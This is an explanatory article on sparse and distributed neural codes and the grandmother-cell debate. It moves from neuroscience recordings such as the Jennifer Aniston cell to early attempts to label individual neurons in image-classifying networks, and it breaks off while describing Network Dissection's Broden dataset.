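# Sparse and distributed representations in neural networks, and whether single neurons stand for concepts

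## Local, sparse and dense codes, and the dispute over single cells before deep learning

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting the connections among many simple units. It takes in numbers that describe an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces an answer, such as the label "dog". Between the input and the answer are one or more hidden layers of units, also called neurons by analogy with nerve cells. Each hidden neuron multiplies each incoming number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a learned offset, and applies a nonlinearity, a fixed function that in many networks turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. For neuron j, it is h_j = f(Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j), where the x_i are the incoming numbers, the w_ji are the weights, b_j is the offset and f is the nonlinearity.

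The activations across a hidden layer together form the network's internal representation of the input. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, pointed out that a network without hidden units has no such representation. It can use only the coding that the outside world supplies, and it tends to map similar inputs to similar outputs. A hidden layer can recode the input, which raises the questions of how many neurons are active at once in the new code, whether any single neuron stands for something a person could name, and where the network stores what it has learned.

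The answers to these questions are more independent than they look. A layer in which few neurons are active may contain no neuron with a nameable meaning. Removing a neuron that does have a clear meaning may not harm the network, and a neuron whose removal does great harm does not necessarily store the relevant knowledge.

### What a hundred neurons can represent

In a local code, each item has its own neuron, which is enough to identify it, so a layer of 100 neurons, each either on or off, can represent 100 items. If each item instead switches on exactly five neurons, the layer can represent 100!/(5! × 95!), or 75,287,520, items. If any pattern of on and off is allowed, it can represent 2^100, about 1.27 × 10^30. Adding one neuron lets the local code represent one more item and the five-neuron code 3,921,225 more, and it doubles the number of unrestricted patterns.

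A code is sparse if few neurons are active for each input and dense if many are. This is separate from whether the code is distributed. Touretzky and Hinton, who used distributed representations to build a rule-following program in the 1980s, defined them as ones in which each symbol is activity in many units "and each unit contributes to the representation of many symbols". The five-neuron code is therefore both sparse and distributed. Much of the argument over single neurons comes from treating "sparse" as if it meant "local".

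The large numbers are upper limits because they count patterns that differ in even one neuron. A network that used two nearly identical patterns for unrelated items would confuse them at the slightest noise. In practice, the amount of overlap between patterns matters more. In a local code, two items share no neurons, so what the network learns about wolves doesn't affect how it treats dogs unless other connections link them. When patterns overlap, changing the weights that lead out of an active neuron affects every other item that uses that neuron. This lets the network generalise between similar items but causes interference between dissimilar ones. Two random five-neuron patterns share 0.25 neurons on average, and about 77% of pairs share none. Two random dense patterns, each with half the neurons active, share about 25. Sparse codes therefore make it possible to overlap the patterns of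 related items deliberately while most unrelated items share few or no neurons.

The codes also differ in how losing a neuron affects them. In a local code, it erases one item and leaves the rest intact, unless the code keeps spare copies. In the five-neuron code, it affects 5% of the items, each of which still has four of its five neurons. In the dense code, it affects about half of all items but hardly impairs any of them. So when an experimenter switches off a neuron, the complete loss of very few items suggests a local code, while slight impairment of many suggests a distributed one.

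### Two kinds of sparseness, and a measure that can mislead

Sparseness can mean that few neurons fire for a given input (population sparseness) or that a given neuron fires for few inputs (lifetime sparseness, which many papers call selectivity). In a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, population sparseness describes a row and lifetime sparseness a column. For on/off neurons, the average over all rows equals the average over all columns, because both are the fraction of cells in which a neuron fires. Individual rows and columns can still look quite different. If five neurons out of 100 fire for every input and the other 95 never fire, each input activates only 5% of the layer, but no neuron distinguishes one input from another. With graded responses, even the averages can differ. According to *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, a study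 of the inferotemporal cortex (the last stage of the monkey's object-recognition pathway), Franco and colleagues had found the two quantities identical there, but a later analysis by Lehky and colleagues contrasts with that result.

Real activations are rarely on or off, and the usual measure for graded ones comes from Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls:

a = (mean of r)² / mean of (r²),

where r is the response, taken across neurons for one input or across inputs for one neuron. Let one neuron out of ten respond with strength 1 and the rest with 0. The mean is 0.1, its square is 0.01, the mean of the squares is 0.1, and a = 0.1. If all ten respond equally, numerator and denominator are the same and a = 1. For on/off neurons a is simply the fraction that is on. The scale runs against its name, since a low value means a sparse code.

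The Treves–Rolls measure of sparseness needs careful interpretation when responses are graded. Consider a cell that gives one spike (one electrical pulse) to each of 99 pictures and ten spikes to the hundredth. The cell appears to pick out one picture, and counting responses above a threshold gives a sparseness of 1%, but the Treves–Rolls value is about 0.60. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, object more generally that the measure may mostly reflect variation among the common weak responses and very little about the rare strong ones. This objection affects how to interpret Rolls and Tovee (1995), whose recordings from the monkey's temporal cortex gave an average sparseness of about a third. Other authors often compare that result with human figures of 1% or less. Part of the gap is due to differences between brain areas, and part may be due to different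 definitions of sparseness.

### Gnostic cells, grandmother cells and cardinal cells

The question of whether one cell can stand for one thing is older than computers. In 1890, William James imagined a "pontifical" cell on which all the others converge and to which consciousness attaches. The physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected the idea in 1940 in favour of "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell". *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the modern proposal to the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, author of *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967).

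Konorski drew on three lines of evidence. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells in successive stages of the visual system respond to more specific shapes while tolerating more variation in position. Damage to the inferior temporal cortex left monkeys poor at telling objects apart by sight. Some patients with brain injuries lose the ability to recognise one kind of thing, such as faces, but can still recognise others. Konorski inferred that the hierarchy continues up to single cells, which he called "gnostic neurons", for things such as faces, hands and places. He also inferred that these cells are grouped into fields by category, so that destroying a field would abolish recognition of its category.

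The term "grandmother cell" comes from a humorous story that Jerry Lettvin, who taught at MIT, told students around 1969. In it, a fictitious neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to one's mother, however she appears. He removes all of them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Afterwards Portnoy remembers a red dress moving around the house but not who wore it, and he can conceive of mothers in general but not of his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Lettvin's story gave the mother thousands of cells, although later critics often attacked the idea that exactly one cell stands for one's grandmother. The surgeon also tests what the cells do by removing them and observing what Portnoy loses, a step missing from most later recording studies.

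Within a few years, Gross and colleagues reported cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that responded selectively to hands and faces, and Konorski regarded them as confirmation. But they do not meet a strict standard, because even the most selective face cells usually respond to a variety of individual faces, if more weakly, and different cells are sensitive to different aspects of a face. We would expect these responses if the pattern of activity across a group of cells encoded a face's identity.

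Horace Barlow, who had described "bug detectors" in the frog's retina in 1953, took a position in between. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), he set out five "dogmas". The first is that understanding nervous function requires studying the interactions of individual cells. The second is that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. The third is that experience and development match the feature that triggers a cell to patterns that recur in the input. The fourth, and boldest, is that perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of the very many high-level neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as what a word symbolises. The fifth is that faster firing means greater certainty that the feature is present.

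Barlow thought a percept has too many aspects for a single cell to capture. He called his proposed cells "cardinal" cells because a church has more cardinals than popes. A scene would activate a few of them in combination, much as a sentence combines a few words. In the terms used above, this is a sparse distributed code whose individual neurons still have meanings, a possibility that is easy to overlook when the debate has only two sides.

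### Patterns as concepts

By the 1980s psychologists could use working networks to support their arguments. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of the two-volume collection edited by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), acknowledge that a local code, with one computing element for each entity, is easy to understand and build because the physical network mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it. They also describe the advantages of representing each entity as a pattern of activity over many elements. Their best-known example concerns generalisation: someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. If overlapping patterns represent the two animals, a network can generalise this way without extra machinery, because most of the weights that change when it learns about chimpanzees are also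 used for gorillas.

The chapter also shows that broadly tuned neurons can be more precise as a group than narrowly tuned ones. If each neuron responds to any point inside a circular zone on a plane, and the zones overlap, the set of active neurons changes whenever a point crosses the edge of a zone. Precision therefore depends on the number of zones and the length of their edges, and larger zones have longer edges. In a space of k dimensions, with n neurons and zones of radius r, precision is proportional to n × r^(k−1), so doubling the radius on a plane doubles the precision. However, two points close together activate a merged set of neurons from which neither point is easy to recover. This scheme, known as coarse coding, works when few things need to be represented at once.

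Paul Smolensky, a member of the same research group, analysed mathematically what a neuron is. The activity of a layer with n neurons is a point in an n-dimensional space, and each neuron is one axis. If a concept is a pattern of activity, it is a direction in this space, generally not along any axis. Smolensky showed that if a network only took weighted sums, it could be described equally well in neuron coordinates or concept coordinates. Nonlinearities make the two descriptions no longer equivalent, because they act on each neuron separately. Damage does the same, because removing one neuron slightly disturbs many concepts. In 1988, *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* drew the philosophical conclusion that single units stand for features too fine for ordinary vocabulary and that nameable concepts exist only at the level of patterns, so the later search for concept neurons is in effect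 a search for exceptions to this view.

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked what code would suit natural scenes, rather than what cells respond to. Their model writes a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of learned image elements, I(x, y) = Σ_i a_i φ_i(x, y). It adjusts both the elements φ_i and the coefficients a_i to minimise the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients. The penalty favours descriptions in which most coefficients are near zero. Trained on 16-by-16-pixel patches of outdoor scenes, the model learned elements that were small, oriented and confined to a band of spatial frequencies, like the stripes and edges to which cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond. Pressure towards sparseness had produced units that a person can describe, although nobody had specified the features in advance. However,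 the elements were edges rather than objects, and a patch still needed several of them.

### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Evidence about objects and people came from surgery for epilepsy. To find where a patient's seizures begin, surgeons sometimes leave electrodes in the brain for a week or more, and fine wires at the tips can record individual cells. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded cells in the medial temporal lobe of eight such patients. This region includes the hippocampus and has more to do with memory than with sight. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. Later the same day, the patient saw three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had made a cell respond. These test sessions used an average of 88.6 pictures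 of about 14 people or things, and showed each picture six times.

The team recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and 650 were small clusters whose spikes the equipment could not separate. A response counted if it exceeded the resting rate by five standard deviations and contained at least two spikes. By that standard, 132 units responded to something, each to 2.8% of the pictures on average. To test whether a unit responded to a person rather than a particular photograph, the team treated it as a detector. They lowered a threshold on the unit's response and plotted the share of that person's pictures that exceeded it against the share of all other pictures that did. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that performs at chance. For 51 units, the area was larger for one person or thing than for any of 99 random sets of pictures.

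One cell in a patient's left hippocampus fired to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, with about five spikes each time. It fired to none of the other 80 pictures, not even those of her with Brad Pitt, and was almost silent before a picture appeared. A cell in another patient fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry in costume as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not to other women dressed as Catwoman. These images and words share no visual feature. Eight of the 132 responsive units fired to a name as well as a face.

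Quian Quiroga and colleagues decline to call these grandmother cells, for three reasons. First, eight of the 51 units responded to more than one person. Second, a half-hour session covers only a tiny portion of what a patient could recognise. Third, if a cell fired to just one of the many thousands of things a person knows, an experimenter with a hundred pictures would be unlikely to find it, so finding such cells regularly suggests that each has several triggers. The Aniston cell did have more than one, since in a session the next day it also fired to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*.

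The recordings do establish that a very small number of cells can carry explicit information about identity. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a review of such work, adds that one can tell from the cells' firing which person is on the screen, but in general not which photograph.

### How many concepts does a cell have?

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned the argument from luck into an estimate. Let a be the fraction of all the things a person knows that make a given cell fire. With U such things, a grandmother cell has a = 1/U and a cell in a fully distributed code has a = 1/2. If every value of a is equally likely beforehand and the cell responds to s out of S pictures, Bayes' rule gives a the probability density

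(S + 1) × C(S, s) × a^s × (1 − a)^(S−s),

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S. The mean of this distribution is (s + 1)/(S + 2). A perfect grandmother cell whose one trigger was among 100 pictures would therefore get an estimate of about 2%, which for someone who knows 10,000 things comes to 200 concepts. One cell's record cannot settle the matter.

Pooling data across cells improves the estimate, because silent cells are also evidence. From 1,425 units in 11 patients, Waydo and colleagues estimated that a cell responds to a mean of 0.54% of objects, with a likely range of 0.2% to 1%. They assumed that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object and has about a billion neurons in this region. Each cell would then respond to some 50 to 150 different things, and a typical picture would activate around five million cells. The true percentage could be lower,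 because the electrodes miss neurons that never fire, and because the patients saw pictures of celebrities and relatives, who may activate more cells than strangers do.

The estimate assumes that all cells are equally selective, but its own check gives reason to doubt this. At 0.54%, the model predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session. The experimenters saw about eight, although the number of pictures that drew a response was close to the prediction, so the responses were concentrated in fewer cells than the model predicts. Magyar and Collins examined this with newer data, in which 1,019 of 1,194 hippocampal units responded to none of about 97 pictures, 113 to exactly one, and 62 to two or more. No single value of a fits those counts. A model with two populations fits them well, with about 6% of cells responding to 2.6% of things and the other 94% responding to 0.1%.

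With the same 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a cell in the small group would respond to 260 to 780 concepts and a cell in the large group to 10 to 30. Most cells would then be closer to a local code than Waydo's average suggests, though still short of it. Cells in the small group are also much more likely to respond to something during a session, so published figures overrepresent them. The two-population model fits less well outside the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

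Larger recordings have produced broadly similar results. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019), 785 of 4,917 units responded to at least one of 100 pictures. Two studies from 2025 point more towards coding by patterns of activity across neurons. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* found that about 14% of the neurons examined were selective for categories. It proposes that such a cell responds to a region in a space of visual features, and so appears tuned to the categories that fall within that region. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* reports that, in recordings of 721 neurons from 24 people, information about five visual categories was spread across the recorded groups.

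### Bowers and his critics

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argued in *Psychological Review* in 2009 that results like these favour local codes, and that neuroscientists had dismissed grandmother cells because of a misunderstanding. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) cites his definition of a local code, in which each neuron stands for a single thing that the person knows and plays no direct part in coding for others. Under this theory, several cells may code for the same thing. The theory does not require a cell for "grandmother weeping" or for a whole sentence, which the brain can build from parts.

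Bowers's central point was that a cell can respond to things it does not code for. In psychologists' local models of reading, each word has its own unit. The letters of "dog" partly activate the unit for "dot", but that unit still codes only for "dot". By the same reasoning, a Halle Berry cell that fires weakly to another actress could still code only for Halle Berry. Bowers also argued that many recordings that found no selective cells had used unfamiliar pictures, for which no dedicated cell should exist.

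David Plaut and James McClelland replied in 2010 that Bowers had taken too narrow a view of distributed codes. They argued that these codes include sparse ones with highly selective cells, so finding selective cells doesn't count against them. Their more fundamental objection was that if a cell fires to several things, something must determine which of them it codes for, and the local theory had not specified what. I can find no experiment that would satisfy both sides by recording responses alone, because both theories predict that a cell will fire strongly to one thing and more weakly to others. Separating the theories would take evidence of whether the rest of the brain uses the weaker responses or ignores them.

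Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that very selective cells exist but doubt that they do anything. Their main evidence is recordings from 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that were sorting pictures into trees and other things. A classifier given only the recordings identified the picture's category correctly 83% of the time. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded to only one category did not significantly change its accuracy, but leaving out 49 broadly tuned neurons, which responded to both categories but more strongly to one, made it much less accurate. None of the selective neurons responded to every example of its category, and even together their responses probably covered too little of the tree category to represent all of it.

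The experiment removed neurons only from the analysis, and a classifier may rely on cells that the brain does not use. Thomas and French add that they know of no patient who lost only the ability to recognise one familiar person. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if thousands of copies of a grandmother cell lie scattered among other cells, no natural injury would destroy all of them and spare their neighbours.

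### Why a network might need selective neurons

In artificial networks one can record every neuron and change the task at will. Bowers and colleagues did so in 2014 with recurrent networks, in which the hidden layer feeds back into itself and can hold earlier inputs while new ones arrive. Their starting point was a weakness of overlapping patterns known as the superposition catastrophe. Suppose that "cat" switches on neurons 1 and 2, "dog" 3 and 4, "sun" 1 and 3, and "bus" 2 and 4. Any one word is easy to read off. Hold "cat" and "dog" in mind together and all four neurons are on, exactly as they would be for "sun" and "bus". (The word "superposition" later became the name of a theory about how networks store more features than they have neurons.)

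Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), who include Bowers, describe in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* how networks that had to recall a series of words developed many neurons that were completely selective for a letter or a word. For example, every input containing the letter "j" activated one such neuron more than any input without it. Networks that learned letters or words one at a time developed none. In the 2014 experiments, the number of these neurons also rose with the number of words the network had to hold at once.

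The result is a reason to use local codes, but the argument behind it supports sparse codes more generally. In the earlier layer of 100 neurons, five are on for each word, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words is stored in random patterns. Two words together switch on about ten neurons, and the chance that some third word fits entirely inside those ten is roughly one in thirty. Five words together switch on about 23 neurons, and several unwanted words will usually fit. A sparse distributed code therefore works when it represents only a few words at once but fails when it represents more, while a local code still works. A network that classifies photographs takes one picture at a time and gives one label, so this argument is no reason to expect object neurons in it.

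## The first searches for concept neurons in image networks, 2012 to 2014

Researchers began looking for object neurons as soon as networks could label photographs well, although a network that labels one photograph at a time may not need them. Most of the early searches used AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced in 2012. It sorts photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures, into 1,000 categories.

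### Channels and the images that excite them

AlexNet, a convolutional network, has 96 filters in its first layer, each a grid of weights that covers 11 by 11 pixels. The network places a filter over one corner of the image, computes the weighted sum of the pixels under it and applies the nonlinearity. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats this until it has covered the whole image. The result is a 55-by-55 map of activations, called a channel, which records where the filter's pattern occurs. Because the weights are the same at every position, researchers usually treat the whole channel as one neuron and often take the largest value on the map as its response.

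Later layers apply their filters to the channels below instead of to pixels, and pooling layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The fifth and last convolutional layer has 256 channels, and pooling reduces each one to a 6-by-6 map. It is followed by two hidden layers of 4,096 neurons each, which have no maps, and an output layer with one neuron per category. The output layer is a local code by design, but nobody has assigned meanings to the neurons in the hidden layers.

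A first-layer filter is easy to interpret because its weights can be displayed as a small picture. The weights of a fifth-layer neuron are harder to interpret because they apply only to other channels. The simplest way to study such a neuron is to run a large set of images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most strongly. If φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for image x, and e_i is a list with 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere, the top image for neuron i is the x that maximises ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩. The method needs no labels and works on any neuron, and physiologists had long characterised cells similarly. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) displays, for each of 20 neurons, the 24 image regions out of about 10 million that activate it most strongly. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) added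 a way to find the pixels responsible, which is to set every other activation in the layer to zero and then run the network's operations backwards to the image.

Such displays are persuasive, but they show only 24 regions out of 10 million, or about one in 417,000. If all 24 are dog faces, they show only what activates the neuron most strongly. The regions ranked 25th onwards might be teapots that activate it almost as strongly, or the neuron might not respond to most dogs.

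### A face neuron from unlabelled video

Le, Ranzato and colleagues made the most ambitious early search in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), which they presented at a conference in 2012. They wanted to know whether a network could develop a "grandmother neuron" for faces without labels showing which pictures contained faces. They trained the network for three days on 1,000 machines, using 10 million frames of 200 by 200 pixels, each from a different YouTube video.

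The network had nine layers, in three repeats of filtering, pooling and a step that evens out local contrast. Unlike AlexNet, it did not share weights across positions, so each neuron had its own weights and its own region of the image. Each of the three stages learned to reconstruct its input x by minimising, over all training examples,

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σ_j √(ε + H_j(W₁ᵀx)²).

Here W₁ turns the input into filter responses, and W₂ reconstructs the input from them. H_j adds up the squared responses of the filters that feed pooling neuron j, ε is a small constant, and λ was 0.1. As in Olshausen and Field's model of natural scenes, the second term penalises activity, here in the pooling neurons, so training itself favoured sparseness.

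To find a face neuron, Le and colleagues assembled 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were other pictures from ImageNet. For each neuron they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, classified every image above the threshold as a face, and kept the best accuracy. They then reported the best neuron. They used the same procedure for human bodies and cat faces, with these results (percentage of images classified correctly):

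| Concept | Always answering "no" | Best neuron before training | Best of 100,000 linear filters | Best first-layer neuron | Best neuron after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8 | 67.0 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 81.7 |
| Human bodies | 64.8 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 76.7 |
| Cat faces | 64.8 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 67.1 | 74.8 |

The linear filters were random patches of training images, which the team compared directly with each test image.

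Le and colleagues chose the best neuron and threshold using the same images they scored it on, which inflates the score, but only slightly in this case. With 37,000 images, the sampling error in a neuron's accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points, and the same search through the untrained network reached only 67.0%. The neuron's accuracy depended on faces in the training videos. When they removed every frame in which a standard face detector found a face and retrained the network, the best neuron scored 72.5%, slightly worse than the best linear filter.

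Because of this selection, the result shows only that at least one neuron separates faces from other pictures fairly well. It doesn't show how many other neurons carry information about faces, or whether the network depends on this one.

An accuracy of 81.7% also makes the neuron less like a grandmother cell than the figure might suggest. The neuron misclassified about 6,770 pictures. If all of these were missed faces, it missed 52% of the faces, and if all were false alarms, it responded to 28% of the other pictures. Faces were also far more common in the test than in the videos, where fewer than 3% of sampled patches contained one. If faces made up 3% of the neuron's inputs and it were wrong equally often about faces and other things, only about one in eight of the inputs that pushed it over the threshold would be a face.

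Besides their numerical results, Le and colleagues presented images as evidence that the best neuron had learned the concept of a face. They showed the 48 test images that most excited it and an artificial image that they had optimised to excite it.

### Random directions look meaningful too

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) added a control that earlier searches for a neuron's top images had lacked. The paper is better known for showing that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. Its first experiment replaced the single neuron e_i with a random direction v and looked for the image x that maximised ⟨φ(x), v⟩, where φ(x) is the layer's activations. A random direction is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer, with random, untrained weights.

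Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that scored highest along random directions in the space of activations. They used a network that reads handwritten digits and then AlexNet, with images that the networks had not seen in training. In both networks, the top images for a random direction resembled one another about as much as those for a neuron. In the digit network, one neuron seemed to respond to a round stroke in the lower part of the digit, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. The team concluded that the information about meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

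A short calculation suggests why random directions do so well. If v has length 1, then for any two images x and y,

|⟨φ(x), v⟩ − ⟨φ(y), v⟩| ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖.

In any direction, an image whose activations are close to those of the top-scoring image must score almost as high. Late layers in a trained network tend to place similar images close together, so the top images in any direction will tend to be similar. A coherent set of top images is therefore good evidence that the layer has grouped images sensibly, but weak evidence that the neuron stands for a concept.

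This casts more doubt on the method than on the idea that single neurons stand for concepts. Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows of images by eye, without scoring them, and their descriptions were loose enough to fit many different images. They described one neuron as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and one random direction as sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. Neurons could match human concepts much better than random directions do without the difference showing in a handful of images. Smolensky's point that nonlinearities make the neurons' axes different from other directions is also a reason to expect some difference. Szegedy and colleagues also pointed out that top images do not explain how the network behaves on all other inputs.

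### Counting the neurons a class needs

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, argued that even if a neuron's ten top images are all cats, we still don't know how it responds to other cats. A grandmother neuron for cats should respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else. It therefore needs high precision (most images that activate it above a threshold are cats) and high recall (most cats activate it above that threshold). Average precision combines the two by averaging precision over all levels of recall, and it equals 1 for a perfect grandmother neuron.

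They measured this for the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, using objects cut out of photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection with 20 classes, so that a neuron could not score by responding to the background. They found neurons resembling grandmother cells for a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, even the best neuron's precision fell sharply once the threshold was low enough to include a modest share of the class.

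Next they measured how many neurons a classifier needs to recognize each class. For each class they trained a linear classifier, which adds up the 256 activations with learned weights, and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights. They then trained new classifiers on only the top neuron, the top two, the top three, the top five and so on, and recorded how many neurons it took to reach a given fraction of the average precision achieved with all 256. For people, one neuron was enough to reach half the full performance, and 15 were enough to reach 90%. For cats, the numbers were two and 20. At the other extreme, sofas needed 25 and 100, and cows 15 and 100. The median class needed 40 neurons to reach 90%.

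The figure for people probably overstates how well single neurons detect them, because people make up more than a third of the labelled objects in this collection, and a neuron that responded at random would have an average precision equal to that share. The counts also reflect how many neurons an outside classifier needs, which may differ from how many AlexNet's own later layers use.

Agrawal and colleagues concluded that a few neurons resemble grandmother cells but that most of the code is distributed. Further tests were consistent with this conclusion. Replacing every positive activation with 1, which keeps only a record of which neurons are active and where, lowered the classification score from 65.6 to 60.8 for the last convolutional layer and only from 74.1 to 73.7 for the last hidden layer. Most of the usable information therefore lay in which neurons were active rather than in how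 strongly they responded.

The result also depends on the layer and the training. After the team trained the network further on the PASCAL classes, a single neuron in the last hidden layer achieved half the full performance for 18 of the 20 classes. Reaching 90% of full performance took two neurons for cars or people but 40 for sofas.

### Object detectors in a network that names scenes

In the same year, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported what looked like the opposite in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One was trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories, most of which are objects and animals. The other was trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, street or art gallery, without any object labels.

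An experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggested that the second network relied on objects to classify scenes. They took scenes that it classified correctly and removed objects one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least harmed the classification, until the network's answer changed. The objects left at the end included the bed in 87% of bedrooms and paintings in 81% of art galleries.

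To find out what individual neurons responded to, the researchers first identified which part of an image drove each one. They covered a small patch of the image, measured the change in the neuron's activation, and repeated this at about 5,000 positions. A neuron in the last convolutional layer can in principle receive input from a square 195 pixels wide, but the region that affected its activation was only about 72 pixels wide. The researchers then cut out these regions from the 60 images that most strongly activated each neuron and showed them to paid workers online.

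The workers named a theme that the regions shared and marked any regions that didn't fit. They also assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements, colours, textures, shapes, objects and scenes. As a check, workers also saw three images to which the neuron responded very weakly, and they could submit their answers only after marking all three as misfits. A neuron's precision was the share of the 60 regions that fitted its theme, so a neuron with lamps in 50 of its 60 regions had a precision of 83%. A neuron counted as an object detector if its precision was above 75%.

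The scene network had far more object neurons than the ImageNet network. In a later set of slides, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhou reports 151 object neurons among the 256 in the scene network's last convolutional layer, and 59 of 256 in the ImageNet network's. The original paper implies 141 for the scene network, since it mentions 115 neurons that do not detect objects. Zhou gives no precision threshold for the two totals, and the slides include a pool-table neuron with a precision of 70%, so some of the 151 may fall short of the 75% criterion. The difference between the networks is too large for these uncertainties to explain. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that automatic labelling later found many nameable neurons in newer networks too.

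The neurons responded to objects that help to tell scenes apart. Across object classes, the number of neurons for a class correlated more strongly with how often the object is the most informative one for identifying a type of scene (0.84) than with how often it appears in scene photographs (0.54). Many objects had several neurons that responded to them. Fifteen neurons responded to buildings, nine to people at different sizes or doing different things, and six to lamps, each to a particular type.

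Precision among the top 60 images ignores recall, a weakness that Agrawal and colleagues had identified. Gale and colleagues later found an extreme case in one of AlexNet's 4,096-neuron layers. Of the 60 images that most excited one neuron, 59 showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. But the test set held 1,241 images of monarch butterflies, so 95% of them fell outside the top 60, and 72 did not activate the neuron at all.

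Zhou and colleagues also ran a stricter test, using fully labelled photographs to measure how well a neuron's activity identified an object across the whole collection. The neurons they called "object detectors" varied widely in quality. The bed neuron was a good detector, with an average precision of 81%, but the neurons for buildings, sofas and wardrobes scored 47%, 36% and 13%.

### Why one architecture supported opposite conclusions

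Much of the disagreement arises because Zhou and colleagues started from a neuron and asked what the images that activated it most strongly had in common, while Agrawal and colleagues started from a class and asked how many neurons it takes to recognise it. Suppose six neurons each respond only to one type of lamp, and together they cover every type. Zhou's workers would identify all six as lamp detectors with perfect precision. In Agrawal's procedure, no single neuron would be enough to recognise lamps as a class, and a classifier would need all six, which looks like a distributed code. But neurons in a distributed code should each help represent more than one concept, and these six represent only lamps.

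Agrawal and colleagues checked whether classes share neurons by listing the 50 most useful neurons for each class. They found little overlap between the lists, except among related classes, and took this as further evidence of a distributed code. It is hard to see how it supports that conclusion, since separate groups of specialised neurons would also overlap little. The overlap also couldn't have been close to zero, because 20 lists of 50 neurons, drawn from only 256, put each neuron on about four lists on average. The counts show that most classes need many neurons, but not whether those neurons are specialised.

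Whether a code is distributed also depends on what it represents. Zhou and colleagues call objects a distributed code for scenes. A bedroom is a combination of bed, lamp, walls and window, and other scenes reuse the same parts. A neuron that is close to a local code for beds is therefore only one element in the pattern for bedrooms. This may explain much of the gap between the 151 object detectors in the scene network and the 59 in the object network. The natural parts of a scene are objects, which have names. A network that has to recognise objects needs to detect parts of objects, and the useful parts may not be ones that people have words for. Its neurons could be just as consistent as the scene network's and still be harder for workers to label.

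Neither set of counts included random directions, the comparison that Szegedy and colleagues had introduced. Finding 151 nameable neurons favours neurons over other directions only if 256 random directions in the same layer would yield fewer. In 2014 nobody had a way to score thousands of directions without paying people to look at them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) automated the scoring and found that randomly rotating AlexNet's axes significantly reduced the match with human concepts.

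## Labelling and scoring neurons in image networks, 2015 to 2020

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the automatic scoring of neurons. The method used each neuron's activations to mark out regions of photographs, then computed how well those regions matched the outlines of labelled things.

### Matching neurons to labelled pixels

The outlines came from Broden, a set of more than 60,000 images that the team assembled from five existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of its labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Labels for scenes and textures apply to the whole image.

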